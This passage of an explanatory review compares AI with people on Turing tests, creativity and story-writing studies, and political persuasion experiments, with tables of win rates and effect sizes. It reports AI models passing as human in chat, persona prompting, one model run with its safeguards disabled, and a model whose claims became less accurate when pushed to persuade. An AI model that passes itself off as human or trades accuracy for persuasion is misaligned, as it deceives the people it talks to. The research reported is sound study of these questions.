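| GPT-4.5, no persona, Prolific | 32 of 76 | 42% | −1.4 | Pass | Fail |
| The same win rate in four times as many games | 128 of 304 | 42% | −2.8 | Fail | Fail |
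| GPT-4.5, no persona, undergraduates | 18 of 65 | 28% | −3.6 | Fail | Fail |

The main rule is awkward because it is easier to pass when researchers collect less data. The 76 games are compatible with a true win rate from about 32% to 53%. The stricter rule is harder to pass with less data, so a machine with a true win rate of 52% would probably fail it in 100 games and pass it in 10,000.

Taken literally, "indistinguishable" would also rule out win rates well above 50%. GPT-4.5 with its persona fails by that standard, because interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time and could have identified the AI that often by reversing their choices. Jones and Bergen reply that some people seem more human than others, so an imitator can resemble the more convincing people.

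Medical researchers often state in advance how much worse than the existing treatment a new one can be and still be acceptable. A similar rule here might require good evidence that the win rate is above 45%. A machine that won exactly half its games would need to play about 270 to pass, more than any model played in a single group. GPT-4.5 with the persona passes this test easily, and LLaMa with the persona passes once the undergraduate and Prolific games are combined. The main findings therefore don't depend on the rule Jones and Bergen used.

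### Longer conversations

For the PNAS version, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people through Prolific and made every game last the full 15 minutes rather than five. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's result was only just significantly above chance after correcting for multiple tests.

Both language models passed again, but the extra time may still have helped the interrogators. LLaMa's win rate on Prolific fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56%. That drop could be chance, given the number of games, but interrogators also did better against LLaMa in longer conversations in the first two experiments. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is harder to interpret because both the model and the time limit changed.

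A 2025 experiment by Temtsin and colleagues had a much more negative result. They thought the tests behind earlier claims of a pass had not followed Turing's instructions, and they ran a three-party game with no time limit. Only one participant misidentified the machine. Jones and Bergen cite the experiment as one of two in which people caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

The two designs differ in several ways. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5. Their interrogators could ask questions until they were satisfied, while Jones and Bergen's had five or fifteen minutes and earned nothing extra for being right. The available comparisons suggest that the model and its instructions matter more than the time limit.

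Tripling the conversation time lowered LLaMa's win rate by at most nine percentage points, while removing the persona lowered GPT-4.5's by 37. But nobody has yet shown that a persona would still convince judges in an unlimited conversation, which can run far beyond 15 minutes.

Other live tests also give mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a three-party test in Finnish, in which each interrogator had to ask at least three questions. Only 36 people completed it, a small sample for a claim of parity. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in timed group chats that mixed humans and language models identified who was who with 72% accuracy. Speech seems harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time. A machine can pass in one medium and fail in another,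 so even conversation has more than one threshold.

### Six tasks and 72,191 tests

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested imitation well beyond chat in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, a judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

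*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint of the study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, gives each task a "detectability" score. The score is the average of how often judges recognise human answers as human and how often they recognise machine answers as machine-made. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The last column gives the same score for simple AI judges that the researchers trained on labelled examples.

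| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Detectability, human judges | Detectability, trained AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | Well above the human judges |
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Main colour of an image | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | Below the human judges |
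| Naming objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |

When humans are the judges, AI is fairly near parity with people on all six tasks, and nearest on word association. Results differ more between AI systems than between tasks. In naming objects, for example, the best system fooled judges 49% of the time and the second best 35%. Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-4o on all six tasks, and it scored between 0.44 and 0.56.

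Near parity can also mean that the judges had little information. A one-word association reveals almost nothing about its author. Zhang and colleagues tested this for eye movements by pairing recorded movements with the wrong image, and judges did no better than chance at telling human from machine. People aren't used to reading eye movements, so a machine's success at imitating them is weak evidence of human-level skill.

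The format mattered most for conversation. When judges could question a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, they were right every time, even though the finished conversations had been hard to classify. Part of what had looked like a lack of social skill was a safety feature, since the model sometimes gave itself away by saying it was an AI and refusing to answer. When Zhang and colleagues then ran the live test using LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, the judges made some mistakes, though they did better as the number of exchanges grew.

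How well a system imitated humans also had little to do with how well it performed its task. Among the captioning systems, GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP was the better imitator. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, passed for human slightly more easily than ChatGPT-3.5. Progress in one is therefore a poor guide to progress in the other. An August 2026 article in *Science*, which the University of Cambridge summarises in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), argues for moving away from imitation of humans as the way to think about AI progress.

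Human judges may improve, which would raise the threshold. Unlike a chess rating, a win rate in the Turing test depends on what people expect of machines, and those expectations change. So far, the evidence that judges can improve is modest. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were better than other people at spotting machine answers, but that brief practice with feedback made no statistically significant difference. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often.

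The trained AI judges did better than the human judges on most tasks, but they had the advantage of having studied many labelled answers. When Zhang and colleagues cut the AI judges' training to the few examples that the human judges saw in the practice round, the human judges did better on captions and colours and about as well on conversation. The AI judges still did better on the other three tasks.

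Chatbots without such training are often bad at detecting AI. In *Human or Machine?*, nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy on spoken dialogues, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, ten points below the human judges. AI judges also did worse than people in the *Turing Hotel* group chats. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. A detector trained to recognize particular models can identify them from a sentence or two, but a general-purpose chatbot can't replace it, so there is still a practical case for rules that require bots to identify themselves.

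## Stories, poems and idea tests: average people, experts and the best

In most tests of creative work, judges rate how good a piece is rather than guess who wrote it, as they would in a Turing test. Judged on quality, AI has overtaken some groups of people but not others. Language models beat the average person on some short tests of ideas, and ordinary readers often prefer AI stories when they don't know who or what wrote them. But expert readers in a large 2025 study rejected AI prose by a wide margin until the researchers retrained one of the models on the books of the author it had to imitate.

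### Two tests of ideas

Psychologists have two popular tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the alternate uses task, people get a few minutes to list as many original uses as they can for an everyday object, such as a brick. Building a house is an ordinary answer, while *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counts using the brick as a paperweight as more creative. Human raters usually score the answers, which takes a long time and leaves room for disagreement.

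The divergent association task needs no raters. People list ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program then looks up a vector for each word, which is a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it in a huge collection of text. Words that keep similar company, such as "shoes" and "soccer", have vectors that point in similar directions, while the vectors for "rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of words $i$ and $j$, the score is

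$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\cos\theta_{ij}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all 45 pairs. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An average cosine of 0.19 gives a score of 81, which is about the average among the 26,585 people in the data that Zhuo and colleagues used.

Automatic scoring makes it easy to compare machines with very large numbers of people, but the test measures only whether a combination of ten words is new, not whether it has value, which is the other half of creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions the test on these grounds and compares language models with a program that draws words at random from a dictionary database. The program has no ideas, yet most of the words it draws will have little to do with one another. Psychologists trust the test because people who score well on it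 also tend to do well on other creativity tests, but that link might not hold for language models.

### The average person and the top tenth

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the biggest comparison on this test, with scores from many language models and 100,000 people. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, beat the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly matched it. The researchers later added models released up to June 2025, several of which also beat the average. But no model matched the average score of the top half of the human sample, let alone the top tenth. On this test, AI therefore reached human level in 2023 if the standard is the average person, but had not reached it by mid-2025 if the standard is the top half.

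In a bell-shaped distribution, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile, and the average of the top tenth at about the 96th. A model can therefore outscore most people and still score below the average of the top half. GPT-4 did this when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Its average rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

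The best humans also had an advantage because the researchers picked the top tenth using the same scores they then compared with the models'. Some of those people were probably lucky and would do a little worse on a second attempt, while each model's result was an average of 500 attempts. Retesting the top tenth with new word lists would give a fairer comparison, and they would probably still be ahead of the models, but by a smaller margin.

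A second large comparison reached much the same conclusion. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, apparently an early version of Shen and Uzzi's *Human versus Machine Creativity* (2026), found that machines were no more creative on average than diverse groups of people and that the highest scorers were human. A scale with several levels, such as the OECD's five-level scale for creativity, can record both findings, whereas a single date for when AI reaches human level can't.

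Results are less consistent across a wider range of tests. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed the research up to June 2026 and found that models beat average people on divergent thinking in most independent comparisons. The advantage ranged from about 0.5 standard deviations, where the typical model answer beats about 69% of people, to about 2.6, where it beats more than 99%. Part of the advantage depends on how many ideas the models produce.

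Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite one study in which people beat GPT-3.5 on the alternate uses task and another, with a different scoring method, in which GPT-3.5 beat people. They also cite a study that put GPT-4 in the top 1% for originality on the Torrance tests, an older set of creativity tests, although GPT-4 fell well short of the top tenth on word lists. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) also attributes much of the contradiction to differences in method, and compares AI separately with more and less creative people instead of with one human average.

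### Bigger models, smaller gains

These comparisons can show that a model is ahead of people on idea tests, but not whether progress was gradual. Zhuo and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They gave the word-list test 700 times to each of 35 models, which had between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models generally scored higher, but each further increase in size helped less. The same was true when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 real films and a program measured how varied the language was.

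These results show no sign of a jump. The fitted curve for word lists peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and then falls, and the one for film plots peaks at around 500 billion. The exact peaks don't mean much, because the researchers fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere, and had to rely on outside estimates for the size of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

A model's family mattered about as much as its size. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters raised the fitted score by about 11 points, while Mistral's models scored about 12 or 13 points higher than Qwen's at a given size. The fitted curve for OpenAI's models never reaches the human average of about 81, while Mistral's peaks at about 85. The test probably measures something narrow that depends on how a developer trains its models and how much randomness it allows, since few people would conclude that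 Mistral's models are more capable than OpenAI's.

Newer models don't always do better either. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that the later GPT-4-turbo scored clearly lower than GPT-4. They also raised GPT-4's score just by telling it to choose words with different etymologies, so instructions matter here as they did in the Turing test.

### What blind readers prefer

Judging whether a story or poem is good, not just new, requires readers. Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry experiments became the best-known early result. They asked ChatGPT for poems in the style of ten famous English-language poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and mixed them with poems by those poets. People who were not poetry experts could tell whether a poem was by a human or AI only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Another group rated the AI poems higher overall. Porter and Machery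 suspected that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine-generated nonsense.

If so, the result depended on the readers. Someone who has studied T. S. Eliot expects to work at a poem and may value one that rewards the effort. A general reader with a minute to read has good reason to prefer the clearer poem. ChatGPT had become better than Shakespeare at producing short poems that people enjoy at first sight, though it would be a stretch to call it a better poet.

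Fiction studies from the same year had more mixed results. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's stories equalled or surpassed highly rated amateur stories from Reddit. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), however, the researcher Haoran Chu describes ChatGPT's stories as consistent and logical but less engaging than those by people.

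In August 2026, newspapers in several countries reported a much more favourable result for AI. The study, by Villanova University psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, had been published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT. Readers rated the AI stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing, the area where Chu had thought AI was weak.

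In an earlier version of the study, Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not*, 905 people read a human story and an AI story and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

With 1,682 readers, the researchers could measure opinions of these six stories quite precisely, but six stories are a small sample of fiction, so the result is less general than the number of readers makes it look. Even if the AI story had won in all three pairs, that would happen one time in eight by chance.

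ChatGPT also had help with the hardest part, inventing the story. Its stories were versions of the three human ones, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News). The experiment is therefore a good test of whether AI can tell a story well, but a weaker test of whether it can think of one worth telling.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues used more stories and fewer readers. They collected 100 stories from students and 100 from ChatGPT, all written from similar prompts, and gave each of 380 readers one story. Readers found the AI stories as novel and entertaining as the students' stories, but less absorbing. Because both the students and ChatGPT had to make up their own plots, this study is probably a better guide to how ChatGPT compares with amateurs, and it puts ChatGPT only slightly behind them.

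The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence informally tested AI against stronger, award-winning writers. He posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog and asked readers to rate them and guess whether a human or an AI wrote each one. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers couldn't reliably tell which were which and preferred the AI ones. Eight stories is a small sample, and the blog's readers chose to take part. But they were fantasy readers judging fantasy, so they probably knew the genre.

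### How a label changes the rating

All of these preferences depend on readers not knowing who wrote the text. The Villanova researchers told some readers the truth about who wrote their story and misled others, and people liked a story more when they believed a person wrote it. AI stories that readers believed to be human received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

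In this experiment, readers gave higher ratings to text that ChatGPT wrote and lower ratings to text labelled as ChatGPT's. They couldn't identify the author from the text, so most could rely only on the label. When readers know that AI wrote a text, the effect of the label could cancel the effect of the writing. AI might therefore reach human level in blind tests years before it does in a bookshop that labels AI-written books.

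Researchers have tried and failed to remove the penalty. In five of the experiments that Dolan's PsyPost article describes, people read ChatGPT's poems and stories with either a human or an AI label. The researchers varied the narrator, emotional tone and form, and replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots, but none of these changes consistently reduced the penalty. In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Justin Berg, one of the researchers, calls the penalty "sticky" and says that describing the work as a human-AI collaboration didn't reliably reduce it either.

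### Expert readers and prompted prose

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a study in which experienced judges, rather than ordinary readers, assessed stories using a checklist for creative writing. AI stories met its standards three to ten times less often than stories by professionals.

The most informative study of expert taste is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual graduate training for creative writers in the United States, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Salman Rushdie and Annie Ernaux. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got the same assignments, with instructions and some examples of the author's work. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared unlabelled pairs of human and AI excerpts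 and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The MFA readers were also the human writers, but nobody judged their own work.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on a single author's complete works. They did this separately for 30 of the 50 authors.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $w$, the odds of choosing it are $w/(1-w)$ and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are $(1-w)/w$. Dividing the first by the second gives

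$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 looks like nearly total rejection, but it corresponds to a win rate of 27%. The table gives both figures.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Win rate | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
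| MFA readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

General readers judged that prompted AI had already passed human level in quality, while experts judged it to be far below that level. Both groups compared the same models with the same human writers on the same assignments. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, and the gap between them on quality shrank from 30 percentage points to 12.

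The general readers' 57% reflects a slight average preference for the AI among people with very different tastes, rather than a shared standard that AI had met. The researchers measured agreement between readers using kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers, so knowing which excerpt one general reader preferred would hardly help anyone predict another's choice.

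### Did fine-tuning add ability or reveal it?

A rise from 27% to 58% among expert readers would look like a jump if it appeared between two releases of a model. It equals about 230 points on the chess rating scale, not much less than the 270 or so that GPT-4.5 gained from a persona in the Turing test. Like the persona, fine-tuning made the difference at a single point in time, so the reversal can't be a break in a trend. It is unclear whether the extra training improved ChatGPT's writing ability or brought out an ability it already had.

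The best argument that the model already had the skill before fine-tuning is that the amount of training text hardly mattered. Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relationship between the size of an author's body of work and the model's win rate. If the model had been learning the craft of fiction from an author's books, more books should have taught it more. The fine-tuned model also beat graduates of top writing programmes on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, at a median cost of $81 per author. It seems unlikely that such inexpensive training could have made a poor writer that good.

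Fine-tuning also removed telltale habits of AI writing from the excerpts. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were much less likely to choose the prompted excerpts that Pangram rated most obviously artificial, but this penalty largely disappeared after fine-tuning. Companies train chatbots to be clear and agreeable with everyone, which suits an assistant better than a novelist. Fine-tuning may mostly have undone some of that training.

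However, at least for style, some of the gain from fine-tuning was probably new knowledge. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which a persona prompt doesn't do. The prompted models had examples of each author's writing and still failed, and nobody has shown that a better prompt would have matched fine-tuning. Features of style such as the density of clichés accounted for only about 16% of the penalty for detectable text, so removing clichés can't explain all of the gain. A model fine-tuned on everything Annie Ernaux published also has more information about her style than it had before.

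On balance, the improvement in quality looks mostly like drawing out an existing ability, and the improvement in style looks like a mixture. If a company changed its standard training in the same way, its next model would seem to improve suddenly. Expert readers would see it go from clearly worse than human writers to slightly better, although the underlying ability had been there for some time. Earlier tests would have measured the product accurately but underestimated what the technology could do.

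The assignments also left out much of what makes fiction hard. Writers and models got detailed instructions about the content, so neither had to decide what to write about. At 450 words, the pieces were about a page and a half long, much shorter than a novel, let alone a bestselling one. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that models in 2025 could not keep a long narrative coherent without human help, though they expected this to change.

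### One good story or a hundred different ones

Judges working out a win rate compare one story with one other and never read two by the same model, so the win rate can't show whether a model's stories are much alike. Scoring word lists one at a time misses the same kind of repetition. Each of GPT-4's lists scored well because its ten words were far apart in meaning, but 70% of the lists contained "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". The most common word in the human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them. If the lists are independent, two GPT-4 lists have a 49% chance ($0.7^2$) of both including "microscope", while two human lists have about a one in 5,000 chance of both including "car".

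Raising the temperature made GPT-4 repeat itself less, so the repetition depends partly on settings. But *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes the same problem in fiction, where a single AI story can seem creative even though the stories as a group are very similar.

Variety also affects how good the best work is. Suppose readers rate stories from 0 to 100, and that human stories average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, while AI stories average 60 with a standard deviation of 5. A reader who gets one of each will prefer the AI story about 74% of the time. But suppose an editor reads 100 of each and publishes only the best one. The best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 88 for the human stories and 73 for the AI ones, so the editor will almost always publish a human story. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI can win most blind comparisons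 and still produce none of the work that people remember. Generating more AI stories helps little, since the best of 1,000 would average about 76 and somebody would have to read them all to find it.

Characters in AI fiction differ from those in human fiction. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 200 human stories from Reddit into a writing prompt and had eight language models write 4,400 stories from the prompts. It then used a language model to classify each main character on eight scales from literary theory, such as complex or simple and open or closed. Most of the human stories left something about the main character unresolved, but most of the AI stories did not. AI characters were also more often idealised or exaggerated types, and they changed more during the story.

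The AI stories share a plot in which somebody learns something and the loose ends are resolved. This may help in a blind test, since a reader judging one story might well enjoy a satisfying ending, though the pattern would become tiresome over many stories. This similarity is a little different from the familiar complaint that AI characters are flat. E. M. Forster, who introduced the distinction between flat and round characters, thought of flat ones as predictable and unchanging, but the AI characters changed more than the human writers' characters did, and most characters in both groups counted as complex.

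Larger models did not produce more varied characters than smaller ones, which fits the diminishing returns on word lists. But the study covered small or fairly old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-70B, so this might not hold for today's best. The models tended to write tidy endings, but when Brei and colleagues ran each prompt repeatedly, only 3% led to the same kind of ending every time. The classifications are also imperfect, because the experts who labelled the test stories agreed only moderately.

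People who work with AI may also come to produce more similar ideas. A study by Lai, Beaty and colleagues, described in Penn State's *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026), compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. Partners took turns at the alternate uses task and at writing stories. The pairs with AI listed about 12 uses per object, against 10 for the human pairs, and their ideas at first seemed more original. But the chatbot's ideas were about 13 words long and the people's about three, and the AI advantage in originality vanished once the researchers adjusted for length. Earlier studies of the alternate uses task may have overrated AI for the same reason. The word-list test avoids this problem by fixing the length of the answer.

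The human pairs also produced more varied ideas, and their lead grew as they went on. When the researchers looked at one partner's ideas alone, people who worked with another person still had more varied ideas than people who worked with AI, so the chatbot's own ideas don't fully explain the gap. Beaty thinks people draw on their own odd experiences, while a chatbot's training makes it predictable. Lai suggests, more tentatively, that people were less engaged when their partner was a machine, which could be why their own ideas were less varied.

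## Persuasion, negotiation and emotional support: social skill on a continuous scale

Researchers can measure the results of many social tasks directly, without judging the performance itself: how far a persuader shifts someone's opinion, what share of the money a negotiator wins, or how much less distressed a person is after talking to a good listener. AI has improved fairly smoothly at political persuasion, the best studied of these tasks, and by late 2025 it was shifting opinions further in text conversations than elite debaters could. Results in negotiation are mixed, and AI is much better at emotional support in single exchanges than over several weeks.

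In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader and then rate it again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. If both groups start with the same average rating, and the first group finishes at 58 and the control group at 50, the persuader's effect is 8 percentage points.

Nothing special happens at 8 or 10 points. A company may still choose a level at which to act, as some AI developers do in their safety rules on manipulation, but measuring the skill doesn't require one.

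### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published later that year. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The models differed more than ten-thousandfold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. If $S(C)$ is the average effect of a model trained with compute $C$, and $C_0$ is the compute of some model chosen for comparison, the fitted line is

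$$S(C) = S(C_0) + 1.59\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, so each extra point takes about 4.3 times as much compute as the last. The table compares this with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the compute, open models with identical chat training | 1.83 |
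| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.50 |
| Picking the most promising reply at each turn, open models | 2.32 |
| Picking the most promising reply at each turn, companies' own models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The GPT-4o update changed only the model's post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. To match the update's 3.5-point gain through compute alone, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute. The update would therefore look like a jump in ability on a plot of persuasiveness against compute. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among the companies' own models, which all differ in post-training.

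To pick a reply, the model drafts at least 12 answers at each turn, and a second model trained on earlier conversations predicts which one will change the person's mind most. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Most of these methods seem to work by adding more information to the conversation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

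### Diminishing returns and steady gains

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), seems to disagree. It tested short political messages written by 24 models on 25,982 adults in the United States and reported "sharply diminishing returns" to model size. The leading models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, were barely more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size.

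But both studies found the same kind of curve. In the earlier one, persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, or $1.26 \times \ln 10 \approx 2.9$ points for every tenfold increase. Curves with an extra bend fitted the data no better. A constant gain per tenfold increase is a straight line on a logarithmic axis but looks like a plateau on an ordinary one, so someone could use the same results to argue for either steady progress or stagnation.

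The studies differ over how much room for improvement remains. In the single-message study, the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. The leading models already did this perfectly, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected little further gain. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, limits this forecast to single messages from models without special training in persuasion.

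In a conversation, a model can answer objections and keep adding evidence. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. We can therefore infer little about how persuasive chatbots can be from a ceiling on the persuasiveness of single messages.

None of the 24 models significantly beat the human-written messages, but models with as few as 7 to 13 billion parameters roughly matched them. For short messages, AI reached human level at a small model size, and larger models barely exceeded it.

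### Overtaking one group of people after another

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people each hold a live debate of about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other basic details.

With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with an ordinary human opponent. An odds ratio of 1.81 means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time ($1.81/2.81$), excluding ties. Without the details, the same calculation gives 55%, with a margin of error from 46% to 64%, so GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people.

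Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 was not statistically significant. They had miscalculated when they originally credited the personal details for the difference. Since personalisation added less than half a point in the much larger UK experiments, some of GPT-4's apparent gain was probably due to chance.

A newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was more persuasive than people who earned money when they succeeded. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) paired quiz takers with persuaders who argued for a randomly chosen answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers agreed with human persuaders 59.9% of the time and with Claude 67.5% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so quiz takers who ignored the chat would have agreed half the time. Claude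 was therefore about 17.5 points above chance, compared with 9.9 for people. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly better than the human persuaders overall.

In live text conversation, AI models reached the level of ordinary people somewhere around 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 was about as good as they were, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better, and the result for DeepSeek v3 was inconclusive. The point at which models match people also depends on the subject and setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in context.

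AI took longer to beat experts, though perhaps not much longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several groups of people on the same ten UK policy issues. One group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament. Another was made up of debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

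| Persuaders | Number of people | Average effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any stage of their own conversations. Their average rose by only about a point, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately and found nobody who clearly beat the AI's average.

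The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI seems to be about as good as an expert at choosing what to say in a short message, and it wins by saying far more. The distinction has little practical importance for a political campaign, but it matters for a claim that AI has become a better arguer than any human.

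### How a one-point lead disappears

The figures in the table span only five points, from a random member of the public to a coached elite debater. That gap corresponds to about three tenfold increases in compute on the fitted line, or less than one and a half updates like GPT-4o's. People differ so little on this scale that AI can pass nearly all of them without unusual progress, as it did with image recognition.

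If the coached debaters' 9.7 points is the human level, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 8.62 points, was 1.08 points below it. On the fitted line, a model would need $10^{1.08/1.59}$, or about 4.8, times as much compute to close that gap. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o, which on this line would be enough to pass the debaters.

| Model | Estimated compute ($10^{24}$ operations) | Effect predicted from compute | Measured effect |
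|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 38 | 8.62 (starting point) | 8.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 210 | 9.80 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 464 | 10.35 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 38 | 8.62 | 11.76 |

The predicted effect for GPT-4.5 is only 1.2 points above GPT-4o's effect, but a small gain is enough to change who is ahead, as in chess.

The measured effects are less regular. Grok-3, the largest model, has a smaller effect than the debaters, while the updated GPT-4o has a much larger one with no extra compute. The human figure also comes from a different experiment, with fewer issues and a different control conversation, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't establish when AI reaches the debaters' level.

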